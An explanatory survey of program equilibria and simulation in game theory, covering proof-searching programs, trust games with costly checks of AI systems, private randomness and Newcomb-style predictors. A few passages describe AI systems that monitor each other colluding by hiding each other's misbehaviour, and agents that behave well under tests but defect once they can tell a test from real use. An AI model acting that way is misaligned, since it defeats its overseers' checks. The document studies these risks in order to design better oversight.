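Greater reasoning ability therefore has opposite effects on the two programs. Two CUPODs with tiny limits cooperate because neither can prove anything about the other, and they stop cooperating when both limits become large. Their cooperation isn't an equilibrium, though, since either player could get 3 by switching to a program that always defects. Two DUPOCs cooperate only when their limits are large enough, and neither player can then gain by switching. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like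 ones before revealing their inner workings.

They left open what happens when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that if both have the same limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC's owner gets 3 and CUPOD's owner gets 0. In their proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are two symbols that the axioms treat alike. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD. The two searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates while CUPOD in fact defected, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action.

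Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and found a mistake in an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy. The example involves a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues thought this program would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. But in logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the if-then statement, which makes the program defect. By the same kind of circular argument as before, it does defect. So even experts with full access to a short program's code can't always tell what it will do.

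### Copying a simulated partner

Searching for proofs can also be very slow. The programs that Critch and colleagues describe try every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The researchers note that a program could save almost all of this time by trying a known proof first, but the programmer would need a suitable proof for the partner's code.

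Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to the idea of running the partner's program. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε, which stops the endless chain of simulations. Otherwise, it runs its partner's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the partner's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the random cooperation taking the place of the opening move.

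Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first program has a 95 per cent chance of running the second, which has a 95 per cent chance of running the first again, and so on. Each step has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain has 1/ε = 20 steps on average, counting the first program's own draw. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, but without the random draws the programs would keep running each other and never finish.

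The drawback of this small chance is that the program cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects. The defector then averages 3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

| ε | Average number of steps | Average payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.40 |
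| 0.50 | 2 | 2.00 |

Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program can't be written to cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, because it gets the same input in both cases. If it defects with probability *q*, it gains *q* on average, since each defection saves it 1. But its partner copies the defection with probability 1 − ε, so it loses 2(1 − ε)*q* on average. The loss is larger than the gain whenever ε is below one half.

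The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 4, so ε can be as high as two thirds. The paper also shows that the ε program cooperates with DUPOC. If DUPOC could prove that the ε program cooperates, DUPOC would cooperate, and the ε program would then certainly cooperate too, either by its random draw or by copying DUPOC. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, as it does for two FairBots.

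PrudentBot must be adjusted, because it requires evidence that its partner would defect against a program that always defects, and the ε program sometimes cooperates with such a program. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot must accept a partner that defects in that test 95 per cent of the time. After this change, all these programs cooperate with one another, while the original copy-checking program still defects against them all. Players can therefore use quite different methods and still cooperate, which makes these equilibria much less fragile than Tennenholtz's.

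### What shared randomness adds

The ε program may never finish when there are three or more players. With three players, if it has to run both of its partners' programs, each of those may run two more. With ε = 0.05, each program starts 1.9 others on average, and the process has only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this problem and works out which outcomes such programs can sustain.

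In their design, each program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Its step is the number of entries before the first one below ε. A program on step 0 acts at once. A program on a later step simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. The shortening puts each simulated program on an earlier step than the program running it, so the process always ends.

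If all the programs read the same list, they all simulate the same history of an imaginary repeated game, so they can identify who defected first and punish that player together. Cooper and colleagues prove that with shared randomness and a small enough ε, such programs can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, and also outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices. The only condition is that each player must get strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

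If each program has only a private list, the programs cannot reach some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any pirates try to run off with the gold, the first two of them in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
- A pirate can hire a lawyer instead. If two pirates do so, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. One lawyer cannot stop a theft.

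Two pirates can limit the third to a payoff of 9 by both hiring lawyers, so programs with shared randomness can sustain a payoff of 10 each. With private randomness, pirate 1 can submit a program that steals with probability 3/4. The other two programs run separate simulations, and each simulation shows a theft with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of whether pirate 1 really steals. When pirate 1 does steal, the probability that both others hire lawyers is therefore at most 9/16. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond to a simulated theft by stealing too, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, because pirate 1 comes first in the order.

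Cleverer simulations can't solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that any program that uses the others only by running them is in effect on a random step and can respond only to what they do on earlier steps. If pirate 1 steals from a certain step onwards, pirate 2 must be on a later step at least three-quarters of the time for the punishment to work. Pirate 2 could steal in the same way, so pirate 1 must be on a still later step just as often. Repeating this argument requires ever later steps, but each program has to stop at some step.

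Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can sustain a payoff of 10 each without shared randomness, because all the other programs simultaneously detect when one program's text is different. So running programs instead of comparing their texts makes cooperation less fragile, but rules out some agreements that require several players to punish at the same moment.

Many games don't require shared randomness. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. Cooper and colleagues show that private randomness is enough in any game where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff in this way, provided that the players don't need to coordinate their random choices. They also distinguish their results from those for games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to give up some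 payoff to do so.

### What an unreadable partner loses

DUPOC cooperates only with a partner whose cooperation it can verify within its length limit. Critch and colleagues note that it gives no reward to partners made of "spaghetti code", which is too tangled to analyse efficiently. Such a partner gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, while a more readable partner would get 2.

Even a short, simple program can be hard to verify. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if it finds none, so it cooperates with DUPOC. But DUPOC must prove that this search fails, and that proof may need more characters than the search itself was allowed. Whether the proof is short enough depends on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. If it is too long, DUPOC defects against a program that would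 have cooperated.

Cooper and colleagues observe that it may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. This is one reason they prefer simulation, which requires a player to run the partner's program but not to understand it. Another response is to have language models write strategies as readable code, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

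Reading code has also proved hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

### Players who see only part of each other

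People, firms and most software rarely show anyone their full code, but cooperation may require much less than that. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) studies players who think their intentions might show. Someone who decides to defect, for example, may look guilty enough for the other player to notice and defect as well.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. One player intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. The first player also thinks that if they decided to defect instead, the other would notice with probability α and defect in response. Cooperating then gives the first player β*b* − *c* on average, and defecting gives (1 − α)β*b*, so cooperating is better exactly when αβ*b* > *c*.

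The payoffs used here are *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, so αβ must be above one half. If the player is 80 per cent sure that the other will cooperate, a 63 per cent chance of being found out is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The limit on ε in Oesterheld's program follows from the same formula. A player facing that program can be sure that it will cooperate if they do, so β is 1. The program notices a defection with probability 1 − ε, so α is 1 − ε, which is above one half when ε is below one half.

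Capraro and Halpern use the model to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games, where nobody can see their intentions. They suggest that people bring in beliefs from everyday life, where others often do notice their intentions. As support, they cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. The model also correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is higher. This is weak evidence for translucency, since many other explanations of cooperation would predict the same. The formula doesn't depend on how people come by their beliefs, so it applies equally to players who have good reason to think that others can read them.

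Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to partial transparency, where each program receives probabilities for which program its partner is running, instead of the partner's code. They prove that if both players can always change their action without changing what the other sees, the equilibrium outcomes in which players don't randomise are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Even a lot of information about a partner can be useless if it would look the same when the partner was about to defect. In their example, a player tests a partner's program on certain inputs. The partner can behave well on those inputs and defect on any others if it can tell a test from the real game.

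To see how much information is enough, they calculated the equilibria among eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, while varying transparency and caution. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about a partner's identity that the information removed. Caution was how sure a program had to be that it was facing a partner it would cooperate with. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

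Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, cooperation needed a transparency of 0.14 if the information concerned how their partner behaved, and 0.07 if it concerned how similar the partner's code was to that of other programs. When programs required certainty, cooperation needed full transparency.

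These thresholds depend on the researchers' choice of eight programs and on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

Cooperation that helps the players may harm someone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that people assign to check on each other. If two such systems both keep quiet about the other's misbehaviour, they are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers' results suggest that designers of such checks should limit what the systems can learn about each other.

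## Does private randomness spoil trust?

Often only one side can inspect the other, and doing so takes time or money. For example, a customer may pay an expert to test an AI system before relying on it, while the system's maker learns nothing about the customer. Whether such a check makes a deal possible depends on whether it reveals what the inspected side will do or only how likely it is to do it.

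Simulation means running or analysing a copy of another player to learn what it will do. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the player's exact action, including the outcome of any random draws, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. Keeping the draws private protects a player in matching pennies, but it can prevent a deal when the players need to trust each other.

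### Paying to see a partner's move

In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let a company's AI system manage them. If the company has told its system to cooperate, the two sides share a profit of $50,000. If it has told the system to defect, the system takes both the savings and the profit. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

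| | Company cooperates | Company defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When Alice has no way to check what the system will do, the company would defect if she trusted it, so she walks out and both get nothing. Now suppose the company shares its source code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to find out what the system will do. If she pays, she trusts the company only if the system will cooperate.

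If Alice always checked, the company would always cooperate. She could then gain 7 by trusting it blindly instead, so always checking is not an equilibrium. But if she always trusted blindly, the company would defect. In the equilibrium with checks, both sides therefore randomise. Let *d* be the probability that the company defects. Trusting blindly gives Alice 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, and checking gives her 25(1 − *d*) − 7. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so *d* = 7/100.

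Let *s* be the probability that Alice checks. Cooperating gives the company 25 whether or not she checks. Defecting gives it 150(1 − *s*), because it gets nothing if she catches it. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = 5/6. On average, Alice gets 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 and the company gets 25. The company successfully robs her in only about 1.2 per cent of cases.

Having no deal also remains an equilibrium. If the company defects at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice does best to walk out without checking, and the company then gains nothing by defecting less often.

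Alice's checking rate stays at 5/6 for any checking cost between 0 and 20. The rate has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company's payoffs don't depend on what Alice pays her programmer. When the cost changes, the company changes how often it cooperates.

| Cost of a check | Alice checks | Company defects | Alice's average | Company's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
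| 1 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |

If checking costs more than 20, Alice does better to walk out. If somebody paid her to check, she would always check and the company would always cooperate. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the same pattern holds in general. Behaviour can jump at a finite number of critical costs. Between those costs, an equilibrium continues as the cost changes. The simulator's strategy stays the same, while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost.

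They also prove that simulation helps in a class of games they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to a single action. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation in which both players do better than in any equilibrium without it. The proof assumes that whenever the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, the simulated player doesn't care which one she picks.

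### Why the follower needs some doubt

Economists had already studied Alice's temptation to skip the check in games with a leader and a follower. In Várdy (2004), *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, the follower must pay to see the leader's action. If the leader is certain to take a particular action in equilibrium, the advantage of committing disappears, however small the cost of looking. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) explain why in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. The follower can already predict the action and won't pay to see it, so the leader can't influence the follower by changing it and does best to act as if both were moving at once.

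Várdy also found that when looking is cheap enough, the game has an equilibrium with randomisation in which the leader keeps the full advantage. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example of two competing firms can show how this works.

| | Follower produces a moderate amount | Follower produces little |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a moderate amount** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

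If the firms choose at the same time, each gets 6. If the follower can see the leader's output for free, the leader produces a lot and gets 7, leaving the follower with 2. Now suppose looking costs 0.1. In one equilibrium, the follower never looks and each firm gets 6. In another, the leader produces a lot 95 per cent of the time and a moderate amount the other 5 per cent, while the follower looks 75 per cent of the time and otherwise produces little. The leader averages 7 again. When the leader produces a moderate amount, a follower who has looked gets 6 instead of 4. Gaining 2 in 5 per cent of cases is worth 0.1 on average, which just covers the cost of looking. In the same way, the company's occasional defections give Alice a reason to check.

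Some leaders can't randomise like this. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, consider rival pressure groups that choose how much to spend on lobbying. The group that moves first always has a single best amount to spend, so it never randomises in equilibrium, and even a tiny cost of observing its spending removes its advantage. But in a sport such as long jump, the distance the first competitor jumps depends partly on luck, so it is worth a small cost for the second competitor to learn it, and the first keeps the advantage. Morgan and Várdy (2013) found that small observation costs also remove the leader's advantage in many standard models of competition between firms, but that commitment regains its value if players make quantal-response errors.

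Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that the negative results apply to real life, where a follower is hardly ever certain what a leader will do. Experiments support their doubt. Kyle Bagwell predicted in 1995 that the leader's advantage would also vanish if the follower saw the leader's action with even slight errors. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this prediction and found no support for it among experienced players. In another experiment that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe, leaders kept their advantage when the follower's cost of seeing the leader's action was low and lost it when the cost was high.

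### When the draws stay private

Alice's programmer can predict exactly what the company's system will do, but that may be impossible if the system uses randomness that nobody else can see. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar trust game in which Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. A check lowers her payoff by 2.

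| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If a check revealed the robot's exact action, the earlier reasoning would apply. Bob would defect 2 per cent of the time, Alice would check 80 per cent of the time, and they would average 17.6 and 20.

Suppose instead that the check reveals only the probability *p* that the robot will cooperate. Trusting it is then worth 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100 to Alice, and her trust is worth 100 − 80*p* to Bob.

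| Robot's cooperation rate | Alice's gain from trusting | Alice's gain after paying for the check | Bob's gain if Alice trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates. If he replaces it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, Alice will still trust it after checking, because trusting is worth 18.8 to her. Bob gains 0.8. He can keep lowering the rate this way until it reaches 85 per cent, where Alice's gain from trusting only just makes up for the payoff she gives up to check.

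Bob can lower the robot's rate even further. By the time Alice learns the rate, she has already paid the 2 and can't get it back by walking out. She will therefore trust the robot as long as trusting is at least as good as walking out, which holds down to a rate of 100/120, or 83.3 per cent.

At that rate, Alice gains nothing from trusting, so checking leaves her 2 worse off. If Bob's robot cooperates less often, she walks out after checking and is again 2 worse off. Bob has no reason to offer a higher rate, because the 83.3 per cent robot is at least as good for him whatever Alice does. Alice can foresee this, so she never checks. Without checks, Bob's best robot always defects, and Alice walks out.

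Bob's private draws hurt him by giving him too much bargaining power. If Alice could see the odds for free, he would commit to 83.3 per cent and take the whole gain, as a leader who can commit to odds often does. That would leave Alice nothing, so even a small cost of looking is enough to stop her. Bob would do better with a robot that provably had no private source of randomness, averaging 20 instead of 0, so in this case a limit that others can see helps the player who has it.

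The problem extends beyond these payoffs. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The trust game meets this condition because the robot's choice matters only after Alice has handed over her money. A player who moves second can respond harshly to every move except the one they want, and give the simulator no more for that move than she could have guaranteed herself. She then can't recover the cost of simulating. The theorem assumes only that the second player never picks a response when another would be better for both.

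### Where checking the odds still helps

The theorem doesn't rule out simulation helping when the robot doesn't know how much Alice has trusted it. Suppose she can secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. This partial trust reduces the profit but limits what the robot can steal. In the table, Alice now picks the column, and her payoff still comes first.

| | Full trust | Partial trust | Walk out |
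|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob can still lower the robot's cooperation rate a little without losing Alice's full trust. But she now has a better alternative than walking out. She prefers full trust to partial trust only if

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) ≥ 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 10*p* ≥ 75(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. If Bob goes slightly below that rate, Alice switches to partial trust and his average falls from 29.4 to 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2 per cent, where full trust is still worth 5.9 to Alice.

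That is more than the cost of the check, so a deal is possible. In equilibrium, Bob submits the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 per cent. Alice checks about 31 per cent of the time and then either trusts the robot fully or walks out. Otherwise, she trusts it partially without checking. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

An intermediate option helps only if it has a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Partial trust does here, at 10 to 25 instead of 20 to 100. If Alice stood to gain 10 and lose 50, partial trust would be no different from tossing a coin between full trust and walking out, and Bob could push her gain down to zero again. Bob must also value full trust enough that he doesn't prefer to cheat more and be trusted less.

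Checking the odds can also be worthwhile when Alice learns something besides how honest the robot is. In another of the 2024 paper's games, Alice and Bob's robot each choose between two joint projects, A and B, or stay out. A player who stays out gets 1. If the players choose different projects, both get 0. If they choose the same one, Alice decides whether to trust the robot. If she trusts it, cooperation gives each side 20, and defection gives Alice −99 and Bob 40. If she walks out, she gets 9 on project A or 10 on project B, and Bob loses 99. Without simulation, Bob would defect on either project and Alice would walk out, so Bob stays out and Alice does too.

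To keep Alice from walking out, Bob's robot must cooperate about 91 per cent of the time. At that rate, she gets no more from trusting it than from walking out. Alice gets 9 if she joins the robot on project A and 10 if she joins it on project B. Suppose checking where the robot is lowers her payoff by 0.9. In equilibrium, Bob sends the robot to B 90 per cent of the time and to A otherwise. If Alice goes to B without checking, she averages 9, because she misses the robot one time in ten. If she checks, she always finds the robot and averages 9.9, which also leaves her with 9 after subtracting the 0.9. She checks about 99 per cent of the time, and Bob averages about 21.7. Both do far better than by staying out. The general theorem requires the players to prefer different projects and Bob to lose enough if Alice walks out.

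There is no simple rule for telling which other games are like these. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard. Any method that was fast for every game could also be used to solve a large family of difficult problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

### Random passwords and harmful checks

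Private randomness can also make a deal possible. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two partners who can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner puts their share in an account with a random four-letter password. Guessing it correctly would give the first partner 200 and the second −10, but there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends the first partner to jail, which has a payoff of −999.

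Without simulation, nobody tries to guess the password and the business goes ahead. If the first partner can simulate the second's exact choices for less than 100, the first partner will learn the password and steal the money. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so the ability to simulate leaves both worse off. Mixed-strategy simulation would reveal only that every password was equally likely, so the money would be safe.

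The 2024 paper adds a password to the game with partial trust and gives Bob the option of staying out. If Alice can see the robot's draws, Bob stays out and both do worse than if she walked away. If she can see only the odds, they can reach a profitable deal. Hiding the draws therefore hurts trust when it conceals whether the robot is about to cheat, but trust can depend on hiding them when they would reveal a secret that the other player could exploit.

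Simulation can also harm the player who uses it without harming the other player. In the next game, from the 2023 paper, the simulator picks a row and the simulated player picks a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the row player can't see the column player's choice, Left is always better for the column player. The row player therefore picks Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the row player can simulate the column player, a second equilibrium appears, in which the column player mostly chooses Right, expecting the row player to see this and answer with Up. With a simulation cost of 0.2, the column player chooses Right 90 per cent of the time and the row player simulates half the time. The row player then averages 0.9 and the column player averages 2. The original equilibrium survives unless somebody pays the row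 player to simulate. In that case the row player always simulates, and only the outcome that is worse for the row player remains.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, simulation can only help the simulator, because the other player can't profit from being seen.

### What changes if the assumptions do

All these results treat the cost of a check as fixed, but in practice Bob could make his robot easier to analyse or pay part of the bill. In the simple trust game with private draws, the deal would still fail at any cost above zero, and Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues doubt that Bob could bring the cost to zero. If he paid Alice to check, she would be tempted to do a careless job and keep some of the money. Free checks aren't always best. The 2023 paper includes a game in which the simulator opts out if checking is too expensive and the simulated player opts out if it is free, so both profit only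 when the cost is in between.

The collapse depends more heavily on the assumption that Alice always does what is best for her after a check. Suppose she could bind herself to reject any robot that cooperates less than 95 per cent of the time. Bob would then have to offer that rate, at which her trust is worth 14 to her and 24 to him. In the resulting equilibrium, 2 per cent of the time he submits a robot that always defects, she checks 76 per cent of the time, and their average payoffs are about 11.7 for her and 24 for him. But the rule would require her to reject a 90 per cent robot, which is worth 8 to her, after she had paid for the check. Bob knows that an Alice who can't commit would accept that robot.

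A fixed testing procedure can supply this commitment. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies an agent that must pass a series of simulated tests before anyone uses it. The agent can't tell a test from the real situation, and a single bad action ends the process. An agent that misbehaves even occasionally becomes exponentially less likely to pass as the number of tests grows. For example, a robot that defects one time in six has about a 1 per cent chance of passing 25 tests.

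The tests also change which robot Bob wants to submit. Suppose Alice accepts any robot that passes *k* tests, and Bob's robot defects with probability *q* each time. His average payoff is (1 − *q*)^*k* × (20 + 80*q*). For *k* up to 4, this is highest when *q* = (4 − *k*)/(4(*k* + 1)).

| Number of tests | Bob's best defection rate | Alice's average gain from a robot that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −100 |
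| 1 | 37.5% | −25 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 12.5 |
| 4 or more | 0% | 20 |

Four tests are enough to make full cooperation Bob's best choice, even though Alice never sees his random draws or learns the robot's exact rate. The procedure works because it rejects robots she would have accepted if she had known their rates. It also requires that Alice cannot secretly skip the tests, or she will again be tempted to trust Bob blindly.

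The robot's inability to recognise a test is just as important. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this may be hard to ensure as AI systems become more capable and face more complicated situations. A dishonest partner might also hand over fake source code, or change the code after the check.

Another assumption is that mixed-strategy simulation reveals the exact odds, but someone who can only run a robot repeatedly has to estimate them. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that a leader's ideal commitment can do badly when followers see only a limited number of its random draws, because it is at the point where a small error in their estimate can make them switch to a different response. In other games, limited observation helps the leader.

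Suppose Alice runs Bob's robot 60 times and trusts it if it cooperates at least 50 times. A robot that cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time fails this test about 42 per cent of the time, which reduces Bob's average payoff to about 19. A robot that cooperates 90 per cent of the time fails only about 3 per cent of the time and earns him about 27. Bob therefore does better with the 90 per cent robot, which leaves a margin for bad luck, and Alice gains 8 from trusting it. If the 60 runs together reduce her payoff by 2, the imprecise check supports a deal that an exact check would have prevented.

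This works only if Alice judges the robot by its results. If she were already certain that it cooperated 90 per cent of the time, she would learn nothing from the runs and not pay for them. Bagwell's prediction rests on this reasoning, but Huck and Müller's experiment suggests that people may not reason this way.

Alice and Bob also meet only once, whereas Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, study repeated games. In these games, checking whether a partner cooperated lowers a player's payoff. One such check they mention is simulating an AI agent's source code. They define trust as checking less often. A trusting player checks every round until the partner has built up a good record, then checks only occasionally. If a player checks the first three rounds out of a hundred and a tenth of the rest, they need about 13 checks instead of 100. A partner who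 waits until checks become occasional and then always defects goes undetected for about ten rounds.

In Perret and colleagues' simulated populations, this kind of trust helped cooperation most in games with a strong temptation to defect. It also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake, because a player who checks less often misses some of the mistakes and so doesn't retaliate.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to people who use AI systems and the developers who decide whether to make them safe. Unsafe developers save money but face a penalty. The simulated populations settled into one of three patterns: users avoided unsafe systems, widely adopted unsafe systems, or widely adopted safe ones. The last pattern required a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally. An unsafe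 developer can keep earning from users who never check, but a user who checks stops using the system after one round.

Repeated dealings can therefore keep people checking even when most of their partners are honest. But every developer in this model is either always safe or always unsafe, so the model doesn't cover a developer like Bob, who would cut corners at random just rarely enough that users still preferred to stay.

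## Can a stronger reasoner avoid losing to a weaker one?

Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. If the total is higher, both get nothing. One player is an ordinary person, and the other is a computer program that can simulate the person completely. The person knows this and writes 9. The program predicts the 9, so its best choice is to write 1.

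Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit this game to Vladimir Slepnev, who described it in 2011. They find the result uncomfortable because the player who predicts better earns less. The person cannot work through the program's code, but only needs to know that the program predicts well and acts on its predictions.

If neither player could predict the other, any two numbers that add up to 10 would be an equilibrium, including 5 and 5. Because the program can foresee the person's choice, the person is in effect a Stackelberg leader and can pick the equilibrium they like best. A participant in the discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the person could get the same result against an ordinary opponent by showing their number and leaving the room.

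The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. The same discussion includes a smaller game with numbers from 0 to 3, in which the only sensible choices are 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns the person $1 for certain. Writing 2 earns $2 if the program predicts it and nothing if it predicts 1 instead. The person should therefore write 2 whenever the program is right more than half the time.

### A predictor that the agent can predict

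A related puzzle starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two closed boxes and may take both or only the second. The first box always contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor, usually called Omega, expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes Omega as powerful enough to simulate the person choosing.

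By the time the agent chooses, Omega has either filled the second box or left it empty, so taking both boxes seems to add $1,000 either way. But if Omega predicts well, agents who take only the second box usually leave with $1,000,000, and agents who take both usually leave with $1,000. If Omega is right with probability *p*, one-boxers average $1,000,000*p* and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *p*). One-boxers do better on average when *p* is above 50.05 per cent.

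Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein object that it also recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The copy must make the same choice, so each player gets 1 by defecting when each would get 2 by cooperating.

Gary Drescher's version, called "agent simulates predictor", makes the agent the stronger reasoner. Omega can still reason accurately about the agent in general terms, but the agent has far more computing power and can run Omega's whole calculation before choosing, so it learns whether the second box is full. Either way, taking both boxes now brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. Omega can foresee this without following the agent's calculation in detail, and leaves the box empty. An agent too weak to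 simulate Omega might have taken one box and received a million dollars.

### Two searches for proofs

Two mathematical models make the puzzle precise. In both, Omega and the agent are programs that search for proofs about each other. One program uses Peano arithmetic, the axioms for whole numbers that FairBot used. The other uses a stronger system, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove the same about ZFC.

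Omega fills the second box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If it finds no proof, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

| | Omega's search | Agent's search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | Peano arithmetic, no limit on length | ZFC, limited length | Agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
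| **Second model** | ZFC, limited length | Peano arithmetic, no limit on length | Agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first model, ZFC has a short proof that Omega will predict one-boxing exactly when the agent one-boxes. Omega proves only true statements, so any prediction of one-boxing is correct. Conversely, the agent's search always ends, so a step-by-step trace of it gives a proof in Peano arithmetic of what the agent does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1 million. As long as ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that an action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box.

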